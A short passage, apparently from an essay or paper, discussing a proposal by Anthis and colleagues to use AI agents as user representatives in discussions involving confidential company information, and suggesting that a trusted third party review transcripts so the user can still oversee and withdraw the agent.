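Anthis and colleagues also suggest using agents where the discussion relies on confidential information a company cannot share with the public. The agent would then lose much of what makes it a representative, because a user who may not see what it heard or said cannot tell whether it served her well and can do little to correct it. The company could let her choose someone she trusts, such as a member of a disabled people's organisation, to read the transcript under a confidentiality agreement and withdraw the agent's consent if necessary.
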